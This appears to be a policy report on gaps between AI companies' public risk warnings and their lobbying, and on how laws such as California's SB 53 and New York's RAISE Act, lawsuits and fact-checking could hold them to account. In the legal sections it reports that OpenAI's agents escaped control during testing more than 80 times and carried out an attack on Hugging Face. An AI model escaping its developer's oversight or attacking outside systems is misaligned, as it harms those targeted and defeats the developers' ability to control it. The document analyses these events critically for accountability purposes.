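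For OpenAI, reviewers pointed to SB 53, the link with Leading the Future and what they called backtracking on the Illinois bill within a month. The institute also recorded a change in Altman's tone. In 2015 he said AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 he warned of "lights out for all of us". In 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". The lobbying is stronger evidence than the change in tone. Altman is entitled to become more hopeful, but OpenAI was resisting rules in 2023 and 2024, while its leaders still called the danger extreme.

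At Google, different executives say different things about risk. Hassabis regularly talks about extreme risks, and has said it is unclear how controllable superintelligence will be. Pichai, who runs the parent company, said in Paris in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Reviewers found Google "largely uncooperative on policy". The mismatch is weak evidence that Hassabis is insincere, since he may believe what he says and have little control over Google's lobbyists, but it is a good reason for legislators not to treat his speeches as a guide to what Google will ask them for.

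In 2026, Musk told jurors in his lawsuit against Altman that AI "could kill us all". His company has taken no public position on most of the laws in the table. This silence doesn't contradict his warning, but it is odd for a company whose owner thinks the stakes are that high, and anyone checking only for contradictions would miss it.

This finding does not apply to Anthropic, which reviewers credited with generally positive engagement on policy. But the Future of Life Institute noticed a different gap at Anthropic. Amodei's warnings have become sharper while the company's promises about its own conduct have become weaker, most obviously when it dropped its pause pledge. Anthropic's position is roughly that the danger is growing and that the company can't deal with it alone. A company can honestly hold that position, but it means the warnings now support demands on governments more than they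 support limits on Anthropic.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risk "distraction tactics", and the company's conduct closely fits that view. Like Huang at Nvidia, he would do well on any test of consistency.

The index's grades are a poor guide to whether companies' lobbying matches their public statements. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a B− for information sharing and public messaging, even though reviewers called their stance on safety regulation hostile. Only one of the ten indicators in that domain concerns lobbying, and the companies earned most of their credit for things such as publishing documents and signing voluntary codes. The finding that rhetoric and behaviour conflict is the reviewers' overall judgement, made without written rules for identifying such conflicts, and nobody has measured how often two reviewers would agree.

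The index's evidence ends three months before OpenAI's biggest change of position, when Lehane asked Congress for binding rules. To find out whether the gap between the company's statements and its lobbying has closed, outsiders would need to see what its lobbyists have since asked for in the meetings where staff write the bills. They got that kind of view of Anthropic once, when its draft leaked in October.

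## When the law attaches penalties to what companies say

Courts and state attorneys general can order a company to hand over its records, so they don't have to wait for a leak. But they need a law that the company may have broken, and few laws apply to what executives say about AI risk. California legislators wrote SB 53 partly to fill that gap.

### What SB 53 requires and forbids

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies and how it uses outside testers. The law lets companies choose their own thresholds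 and safeguards, so a developer can promise very little as long as it does what it promised.

A company can still weaken a promise in its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law also bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such a statement about whether they follow their frameworks, either. Trivial errors don't count, but a literally true statement can break the law if it leaves a false impression.

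Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than $1 billion of damage or to death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
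- evade the control of its developer or user

A company that lied about how its chatbot affects teenagers would not break this rule, though it might break others.

The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that none of its models can help anyone make a biological weapon. The exception covers the company if it tested the models properly and the tests missed something, but not if managers had seen results showing the opposite. If the chief executive sincerely believed the claim but nobody had run any tests, the statement would probably not count as reasonable.

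An analysis for the California State Assembly lists this exception among the changes legislators made to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. There was a good argument for the exception. Without it, a cautious lawyer would tell executives never to mention catastrophe, and a law meant to get information out of companies would have led them to disclose less. Some lawyers may give that advice anyway, because declining an interview removes the risk of saying something misleading in it. But a large developer cannot stay silent altogether, because it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model.

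The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That is tiny for a frontier developer. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, based on the third-quarter revenue that Mowshowitz reports. Even if detection were certain, a single $1 million fine would deter a company only from reversals worth less than that. Gallagher also complains that the penalty is too small for OpenAI, which investors valued at $730 billion when she wrote.

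A company that misled the public about catastrophic risk would risk more than the fine, because a court's finding against it would also interest its customers and other regulators. The statute leaves open how to count violations, so an attorney general could argue that a company broke the law again each time it repeated a misleading claim.

SB 53 may do more by protecting staff. If employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents tell the attorney general that a developer has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, the developer may not punish them for it. These employees know whether the company follows its framework, which outsiders can seldom find out.

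### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so no company can have broken it yet. It will require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

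The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also changed the test for deciding which developers count as large, replacing a measure of computing power with California's $500 million revenue threshold.

New York's law differs most from California's in who can add to the rules. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describe a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. California gave no agency comparable power over what frameworks contain. If the New York office requires more specific promises, companies will find it harder to comply by promising almost nothing.

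### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing risk tiers

The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times in the law's first year.

The earliest case is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. As Gallagher reads OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it required more safeguards against misalignment than OpenAI had in place at release. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

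OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. This defence is weak because OpenAI couldn't know that the model lacked an ability it couldn't measure, and the careful course was to apply the safeguards. Page 29 does help OpenAI against a charge of deception, since it is hard to argue that a company hid a gap it described in print. The stronger charge is that OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 penalises separately.

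OpenAI published a different document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May to comply with the new law. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for the dangers of cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign each model a tier from one to three for each danger, with different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company published no tiers for any of them.

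OpenAI told *Fortune* it was "confident" it had complied. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document described how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". It had assessed both GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

SB 53 makes this reply hard to defend. If OpenAI assigned tiers but did not publish them, it appears to have left out results that the law requires a large developer to summarise. If it never assigned them, it did not do what it had promised in its framework. Its best argument is that an assessment under the older framework is equivalent. That could work for cybersecurity, but the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. Evading a developer's control is one of the three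 things SB 53 counts as catastrophic, and OpenAI's agents had done a version of it in July.

"It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told *Fortune*. The omission is hard to excuse because OpenAI promised tiers voluntarily.

The timing was awkward too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI made this request in August. Three weeks later, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking the existing version of the law.

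Officials have acted against OpenAI, but not publicly on these allegations. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. He subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) adds that his department was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) quotes him saying his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Since then, no company appears to have been penalized under SB 53.

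### Why Anthropic has two frameworks

Anthropic could have submitted its Responsible Scaling Policy to meet SB 53. Instead, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. Gallagher found the new document much thinner. It defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

SB 53 gives companies an incentive to make vague promises. It penalises a company for failing to comply with its framework, so the attorney general can enforce each specific promise in that document. OpenAI faces an accusation that it did not deliver the tiers it promised, which nobody could say of a company that had promised no particular safeguard at a particular tier. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed the document to be easy to pass.

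The separation doesn't fully protect Anthropic, however. Anthropic may drop a voluntary safeguard without penalty, but the ban on misleading statements covers how a company manages catastrophic risk, including measures outside the legal framework. Anthropic could therefore break the law by telling the public that it had followed its voluntary policy when it knew it had not.

One company's documents are weak evidence for a general rule about penalties. Anthropic might have kept its voluntary policy separate from its legal one to avoid rewriting the main policy whenever a legislature changed a definition. The public is also better off with a detailed voluntary policy and a less detailed legal one than with the legal one alone. But critics expected Anthropic to make the strongest binding promises of any company, and it chose not to make them.

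Legislators could set a minimum that every framework must meet, which would reduce the temptation for companies to write rules that they can't fail. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes, thinks the technology is changing too fast for officials to write good standards. Gallagher partly agrees, and suggests copying financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit.

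### Lying to Congress

To convict a witness of lying to Congress, prosecutors have to prove that the witness made a material statement knowing it was false. Congress can refer a witness to the Justice Department, but the department decides whether to prosecute.

Successful cases tend to concern dates, documents and conversations. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to telling two congressional committees that a plan for a Moscow tower had ended months before it did, a claim that records could disprove.

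Very little of what AI executives have told Congress is a statement of present fact that somebody could check. Altman made one at the May 2023 hearing when he said that he had no equity in OpenAI. He also proposed a licensing agency. To prosecute him over that proposal, the government would need evidence that he did not want the agency when he asked for it, such as a message to a colleague from the same week.

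### Consumer protection

Consumer law gives officials an easier case to prove. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, without showing that the company meant to mislead anyone. For a first offence it usually gets an order rather than a fine, but breaking the order can be very expensive. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

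The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. The commission has announced no case against either company.

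The states have gone further. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive practices and asked the court to hold Altman personally liable. A fine too small to affect OpenAI might matter a great deal to him. The complaint is mostly about everyday harms, such as self-harm and violence, and alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

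California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch, days later.

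The law can apply to statements like these because they can be checked. Whether a company constantly monitored its models, for example, should be clear from its own logs. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer. That might help persuade a judge that no order is necessary, but it does not answer the claim about what OpenAI told people before the attack.

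The investigation has already uncovered facts that no one compiling a scorecard could have found. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. So a subpoena doesn't guarantee a full record either, at least until a judge enforces it.

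On its front page, the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The size of the possible penalties may have influenced that choice, as well as questions of proof. The unfair competition law allows only $2,500 for each violation, but the penalties can add up. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A court that counted OpenAI's assurances in a similar way could impose a penalty far above the $1 million in SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so Bonta could still use a breach of SB 53 in this case.

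### Warnings as evidence

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX companies in California in November. They also rely on the unfair competition law, but where Bonta accuses OpenAI of false reassurance, they quote the most frightening warnings from the companies' executives and add that the companies "are not wrong".

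The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) collects these warnings from all five companies. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Anthropic told investors on 10 November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. The nonprofits use these statements to argue that the companies know how dangerous their products are and have no realistic plan to control them. They are seeking an injunction (a court order to stop) rather than damages.

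Bonta makes a smaller version of this argument when he notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. After those warnings, the company can hardly call such an attack unforeseeable.

If courts accept the argument, an honest warning will become evidence against whoever gave it, and executives will have another reason to keep quiet. Courts could limit the damage by treating a warning as proof that a company knew of a danger, but basing liability on what the company then did. A company that warned about escaping agents and monitored them closely would have little to fear. If Bonta is right, OpenAI gave the warning but didn't do the monitoring.

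### What companies tell investors

For a company's first sale of shares to the public, securities law is stricter than any of these rules. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue the company for their losses over a material misstatement or omission in its prospectus, without proving that it meant to deceive them.

Anthropic's long list of risks follows from this rule. Ortutay (2026) points out in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that SpaceX's list took up only 38 pages. Mills puts Anthropic's at 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta used for its own listing. One of the risks is that Anthropic's models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

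Companies' lists of risks are poor evidence of what executives believe, since lawyers include every danger they can think of. The omissions would be more informative, but readers can't see them. Reports of past events are better evidence than warnings, because a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2023, a federal appeals court let a case against Facebook proceed on that basis. Anthropic had the same reason to disclose that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, instead of only warning that they might.

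A prospectus can also be compared with what a company's executives say in public. In a September essay, Amodei gave AI's growing role in building its successors as a reason for everyone to slow down. Mowshowitz found in the October filing that Anthropic's core business plan depends on that same process, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't achieve this. The two statements are compatible if the whole industry slows together, but Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would do little to slow down on its own. It has since done a bit more than he expected, with its 14-day wait and its training delay. Still, investors got a much clearer account than the essay's readers of how a slowdown would hurt Anthropic.

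Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, Amodei's essays carry a legal risk they did not carry before. Investors who lose money can sue over misleading statements made outside the prospectus as well as in it, but for statements outside it they must prove that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. OpenAI has postponed its listing, so it has not yet had to write a public prospectus. When it writes one, its lawyers will have to reconcile Altman's statements with one another carefully.

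### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it tens of millions of dollars. He later sued Altman, Brockman and the company, claiming they had broken a promise to run it as a charity for the public's benefit.

The litigation brought out private records that bear on OpenAI's public claims. When it launched, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. In a 2016 email, Sutskever wrote to Musk and others that "it's totally OK to not share the science" as the technology advanced, and Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI released that email in 2024 to show that Musk had known. In more damaging private notes from 2017, Brockman wrote that if OpenAI said it was committed to being a nonprofit and became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI replied that Musk's side had taken the notes out of context.

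In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's founders had broken their word, and OpenAI faced no consequences beyond its legal bills and some embarrassment. But the notes are now public, and they show what an AI executive wrote when he did not expect outsiders to read it. Nearly every other accusation of insincerity against an AI executive lacks that type of evidence.

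Lawsuits are an unreliable way to get such evidence. Musk had a personal grievance, a competing company and enough money for years of litigation. His case was about a charity's purpose, so his lawyers looked for records that supported it, not for what Altman privately thought about licensing.

### The antitrust suit over slowing down

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Such an agreement would harm subscribers, who would be paying for products that improved more slowly than they would have under competition.

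This claim doesn't depend on anyone having lied. If the executives meant what they said, the subscribers' case gets stronger.

The subscribers have to prove an agreement, and public support for the same idea is not enough. Competitors often reach the same conclusion separately, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that a complaint describing only parallel behaviour cannot go forward. Altman endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, which looks like coordination but could also mean he agreed with it. US law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for rules, even rules that would help them at their customers' expense. That protection would cover much of what Amodei and Altman have said.

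It would not cover the second step of Amodei's September plan, in which companies would agree on limits among themselves. A private agreement to develop products more slowly is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent, whatever the motive. Amodei evidently saw the problem, because he asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. Altman said safety work needn't wait for a waiver. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

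The case is only eleven weeks old and looks weak on the public evidence, but it could still affect what executives say. A lawyer who has read it will advise a chief executive to call for legislation, to announce only what the company will do alone, and to avoid any public promise that depends on a rival's. But both Anthropic and its critics think a joint promise by every leading developer would work best.

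### Why a change of policy is nearly always lawful

A statement can be false only if it describes something. An executive's claim that a model passed a test can be disproved with records, but his statement that Congress should create an agency can be checked only against what he believes.

In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case on prospectuses, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still create liability if the speaker did not hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if leaving out something about its basis makes it misleading. Amodei might be liable if he put the chance of disaster at 25% while privately believing it was 2%, but he would not be liable for a sincere 25% estimate just because no disaster happened.

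SB 53's good-faith exception follows similar logic. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers exaggeration, though few people have noticed. A company that knowingly overstated its own model's catastrophic risk to make the product look powerful would be making a misleading statement, just as if it had hidden the risk. Anyone who thinks the warnings are marketing could ask Attorney General Bonta to investigate on that basis, but they would need internal documents, or test results that flatly contradicted the warning.

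Altman's move from proposing licences in 2023 to stressing competition with China in 2025 falls outside all of these rules, or very nearly.

| Law | Why it probably does not reach the change |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | He was discussing which laws America needs, not the danger from OpenAI's models, and he spoke before the law took effect |
| False statements to Congress | He gave advice both times, and changing it does not show that he was insincere in 2023 |
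| Consumer protection | Few people chose ChatGPT because of his views on licensing |
| Securities law | OpenAI had no public shareholders, and his preference for a law is an opinion |
| Antitrust | He was advising Congress, which the law protects, and no agreement with a rival was involved |

Punishing AI executives for changing their public positions on risk would be a mistake, because the penalty would also deter honest changes of mind. Constitutional protection for speech and petition would probably invalidate such a law anyway.

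A simpler approach is for legislators to ask about facts. Altman can give any answer he likes when asked whether he supports licensing. A senator could instead ask whether anyone at OpenAI has urged a member of Congress this year to oppose mandatory approval of models, and require a written answer. Other people know the true answer, and a witness who knowingly gave a false one would be committing a crime.

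## What studies of politicians and other industries show about public scrutiny

A senator who asked AI executives about checkable facts would be doing what fact-checkers already do to politicians. Researchers have run experiments to test whether fact-checking makes politicians more careful. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AI executives, so the political experiments are the best available guide to whether a senator's questions would make them more careful.

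### Warning politicians that someone is checking

In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) studied 1,169 legislators in nine American states where PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had a local partner. Between August and October 2012, they sent a random third of the legislators a series of three letters warning that a bad rating could damage their reputations and their chances of re-election. Each letter included two examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "pants on fire". Another third got letters that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy, and the rest got no letters. The second group was included in case politicians behave better whenever they know someone is watching.

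By election day, PolitiFact or the press had questioned the accuracy of 1.3% of the legislators who got the warning and 2.8% of the others. The rate was 55% lower in the warned group, but very few people were involved. Five warned legislators were criticized, compared with the 11 or so expected at the other group's rate. If the letters had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about 5.6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Nyhan and Reifler reported half that figure because they counted only gaps in the direction they expected. PolitiFact's ratings on their own showed no significant difference.

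The letters don't seem to have made legislators say less. During the campaign, the press wrote about the legislators who received letters roughly as often as about the others, and the recipients' websites were no smaller. The recipients may have switched to vaguer claims, but Nyhan and Reifler did not test for that.

In *Fact-checking as a deterrent?*, Ma (2023) tried to repeat the finding with a similar warning to legislators around the time of Donald Trump's first impeachment trial, but found only "limited evidence" that it made their Twitter posts more accurate. The original result may have been partly luck, or politicians may care less about accuracy on Twitter during an impeachment than in an election campaign.

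### Catching politicians in a mistake

Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, tested actual public exposure rather than a letter threatening it. They worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation. For 16 weeks in 2021, they collected every statement by 55 mid-ranking members of parliament that the main news agencies carried. In each of ten weeks, they randomly chose one politician who had said something false the week before, and then one of that politician's false statements. Pagella Politica published its verdict on the Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter. Advertisements targeted at the streets around parliament told the other politicians about the fact-check, so that all of them would know someone was checking but only ten would be caught.

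Those ten politicians had been making an average of 0.67 incorrect statements a week. After exposure they made about 0.38 fewer a week than expected from their colleagues' behaviour, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Part of the fall would have happened anyway, because a bad week is usually followed by a better one. When the researchers compared the ten only with others who had also just made a mistake, the fall was 0.27, or two-fifths of the original rate. Ten is a small sample, but a pilot and an observational study, which brought the total number of exposed politicians to 20, gave similar results.

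The politicians made fewer false statements without making more true ones. Mattozzi and colleagues conclude that they replaced false statements either with silence or with claims nobody could check. The averages support silence better. Before exposure, the ten politicians made about 52 statements a week, fewer than two of them checkable. Afterwards, the total fell by about 6.5, though that result is only marginally significant, and the number of checkable statements fell by about 0.4. So they made fewer uncheckable statements too. The uncheckable share rose only from about 96.7% to 97.1%, though it had little room to rise.

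The fall was larger among politicians whom Pagella Politica had also caught in the previous year. This makes it less likely that they were simply learning from honest mistakes, and suggests that a second exposure hurts more than the first. But members of the same party or parliamentary committee did not change when Pagella Politica caught a colleague.

### What a reversal costs, and what an explanation buys back

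Fact-checkers deal with false statements, but an executive who changes position on licensing hasn't necessarily made one. Other experiments measure how people react when a leader says one thing and does another. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, asked Americans to judge a president's response to a foreign invasion. In some versions the president said from the start that the United States would stay out, and in others the president threatened to send troops and then didn't. The troops stayed home in both, so the difference in approval measures how much support the president lost by making an empty threat.

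Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) report in *Backing Out or Backing In?* that Tomz put that cost at 16 percentage points. They ran a larger version of Tomz's experiment with 2,226 people. They added a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it, and had some presidents say that new information had changed their minds.

| What the president said | What the president did | Reason given for changing | Approval |
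|---|---|---|---|
| "We will stay out" | Stayed out | No change | 51% |
| Threatened to send troops | Stayed out | None | 29% |
| Threatened to send troops | Stayed out | New information | 65% |
| Threatened to send troops | Sent troops | No change | 53% |
| "We will stay out" | Sent troops | None | 41% |
| "We will stay out" | Sent troops | New information | 51% |

The president lost 22 points for an unexplained reversal in one direction and 12 for one in the other. When the president had new information, the 12-point penalty almost disappeared and the 22-point penalty became a 14-point gain. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had found a smaller gain in 2012, when 39% approved of a president who backed down after citing new information and 33% approved of one who had stayed out all along, though that difference could be due to chance. In both experiments the president also had military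 experts who agreed with the change, which is more support than most people have when they change their minds. Levy and colleagues tested the information and the experts separately in a follow-up survey and found that each helped.

These penalties don't seem to depend much on party. *Is There a Trump Effect?* compared Trump with Barack Obama and found that people punished either president for backing down, whichever party they supported, and that a justification reduced the penalty. But Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, showed that part of the measured penalty has nothing to do with consistency, because some people dislike a president who threatens force. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, used the example of a president who breaks a trade agreement to test whether audiences care more about a leader's consistency or the policy itself. People without firm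 views on trade minded the broken agreement most, while those with firm views mostly judged the policy.

An AI executive who changes position resembles a politician who switches sides on a bill. Robison (2016), in *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning*, ran two experiments on such switches. In the first, 1,550 American adults read about a candidate's position on an immigration bill, and rated a candidate who had switched without explanation 0.30 standard deviations below one who had not switched. In the second, 1,078 people read about a member of Congress and a patent bill, and an unexplained switch lowered the member's rating by 0.40 standard deviations. The member recovered nearly all of that loss by citing new information, and more than half by appealing to conscience. But in the first experiment, a candidate who claimed to have weighed the bill's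 good and bad effects was rated barely higher than one who gave no explanation.

The explanation worked even though people doubted it. Those who read that the politician had changed position because of new information still thought political motives, such as winning re-election, had mattered more than policy ones.

Robison also included a politician who had not switched but was accused of it, an accusation that PolitiFact investigated and rejected. That politician still lost 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.04 for a politician who had switched and cited new information. If people treat AI executives the same way, a good explanation protects an accused executive better than a clean record does. Critics who accuse the wrong person also do damage, even if the accusation is later rejected.

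But politicians' explanations seldom go unchallenged. In three further experiments, Robison (2022), in *Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?*, found that explanations stopped working once someone else pointed to an ulterior motive. Even a partisan source with little credibility could weaken an explanation this way.

In his 2025 explanation to senators, Altman claimed to have new information but didn't say what it was. Amodei pointed to Claude Mythos Preview in his June 2026 explanation, which is much closer to the kind that people rewarded in these experiments. Still, both men have critics who readily attribute worse motives to them, so neither should expect the full benefit. The experiments also give leaders a reason to claim new information whether or not they have any, since the people judging them had no way to check. Reporters can check by asking what the information was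 and when it arrived.

### Promises with and without penalties

Political parties keep more of their promises than their reputation suggests. In 2017 Robert Thomson and colleagues published a study of more than 20,000 election pledges from 57 campaigns in twelve countries, counting only pledges specific enough for an outsider to judge. Parties that governed alone kept more of their pledges than parties in coalitions. Coalition parties did better if they led the government or if a partner had made a similar pledge.

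This suggests that the power to deliver matters a great deal. It doesn't show that fear of voters made parties keep their word, because parties also promise things they already want to do. A frontier developer that promises to hold back a dangerous model has the power to do so, since it needs nobody's vote to leave the model unreleased. When Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said that rivals were blazing ahead, he was describing a disadvantage of keeping the promise, which is a weaker excuse than a coalition party has when it loses a vote in cabinet.

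Companies that make promises together have a worse record of keeping them. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's trade association later set up Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental standards that its members had to accept. Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme using the toxic emissions that federal law requires factories to report. They found in 2000 that members had improved no faster than other chemical companies, and concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. A member could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the improvements to others. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that members' plants had increased their pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

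The emissions reports may have done more good than the promises. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose share prices fell most when the figures came out went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Those companies had to publish their emissions but had not promised anything.

Climate pledges have usually attracted less attention when they came due. In 2025 Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu published a study of 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. About 9% had missed their targets, and another 31% had dropped the targets from their reports without announcing a result. The researchers found no significant change in share prices or in the tone of press coverage after the failures. Yet companies had received better coverage and higher environmental ratings when they announced their targets. A company could therefore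 benefit from announcing a target and face almost no penalty for missing it, which is close to the worst case in the deterrence condition described earlier.

### How far this applies to AI companies

Scrutiny seems to work best when someone checks a specific claim, publishes a verdict that names the speaker, and makes sure the speaker knows. Someone who matters to the speaker also has to care about the verdict. Scrutiny of AI companies meets some of these conditions, but not reliably.

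Mattozzi and colleagues collected almost 63,000 statements by politicians across all their samples, and fewer than 4% were verifiable. The share is probably not much higher for AI executives' statements about risk, so fact-checkers should start with the companies' safety documents, which describe particular tests, rather than Sam Altman's interviews.

Public scrutiny is also likely to have less effect on famous executives. Nyhan and Reifler chose to study state legislators partly because the press covers them so little that one bad story stands out. In 2012 a presidential candidate's pollster said that the campaign would not be "dictated by fact checkers". Altman and Musk get press coverage comparable to that of presidential candidates, so one more critical article is unlikely to trouble them. A less famous executive who signs a company's letters to legislators might be much easier to embarrass.

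AI executives don't face voters, but this matters less than one might expect. Mattozzi and colleagues doubt that elections alone explain why the Italian politicians changed, and suggest that the politicians may also have worried about promotion, later jobs in business or their self-image. Most AI executives have careers to protect too. The comparison is weaker for Zuckerberg and Musk, because they control their companies and nobody there can pass them over for promotion.

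The 22-point penalty doesn't predict how many customers an AI company would lose. The people in that survey were judging a president who acts in their country's name, and they gave up nothing by disapproving. A ChatGPT subscriber has to give up a useful product to punish OpenAI, and may not care what Altman once said about licensing. Business customers would probably notice if a company broke a promise about the security of their own data, but such a promise is different from a public statement about licensing.

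Legislators have more power and face fewer obstacles to switching. But many of them have firm views on AI regulation, and Chaudoin's result suggests that people with firm views will forgive a leader who reverses course to adopt their position. A senator who opposed licensing had little reason to hold Altman's 2023 testimony against him in 2025.

Investors might even encourage AI companies to break their pledges. Shareholders had selfish reasons to dislike pollution figures, which can point to future lawsuits and clean-up costs. But a company that drops a pledge to pause will not have to stop selling, so its shareholders may well be pleased, unless a court or regulator has made breaking the promise expensive.

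Exposure would also have to target each company separately and happen often. The Italian politicians' colleagues did not change their behavior after seeing them caught, so a damaging report on OpenAI can't be expected to make Google more careful. The effect on the politicians who were caught lasted for weeks, but the Future of Life Institute publishes its grades only twice a year.

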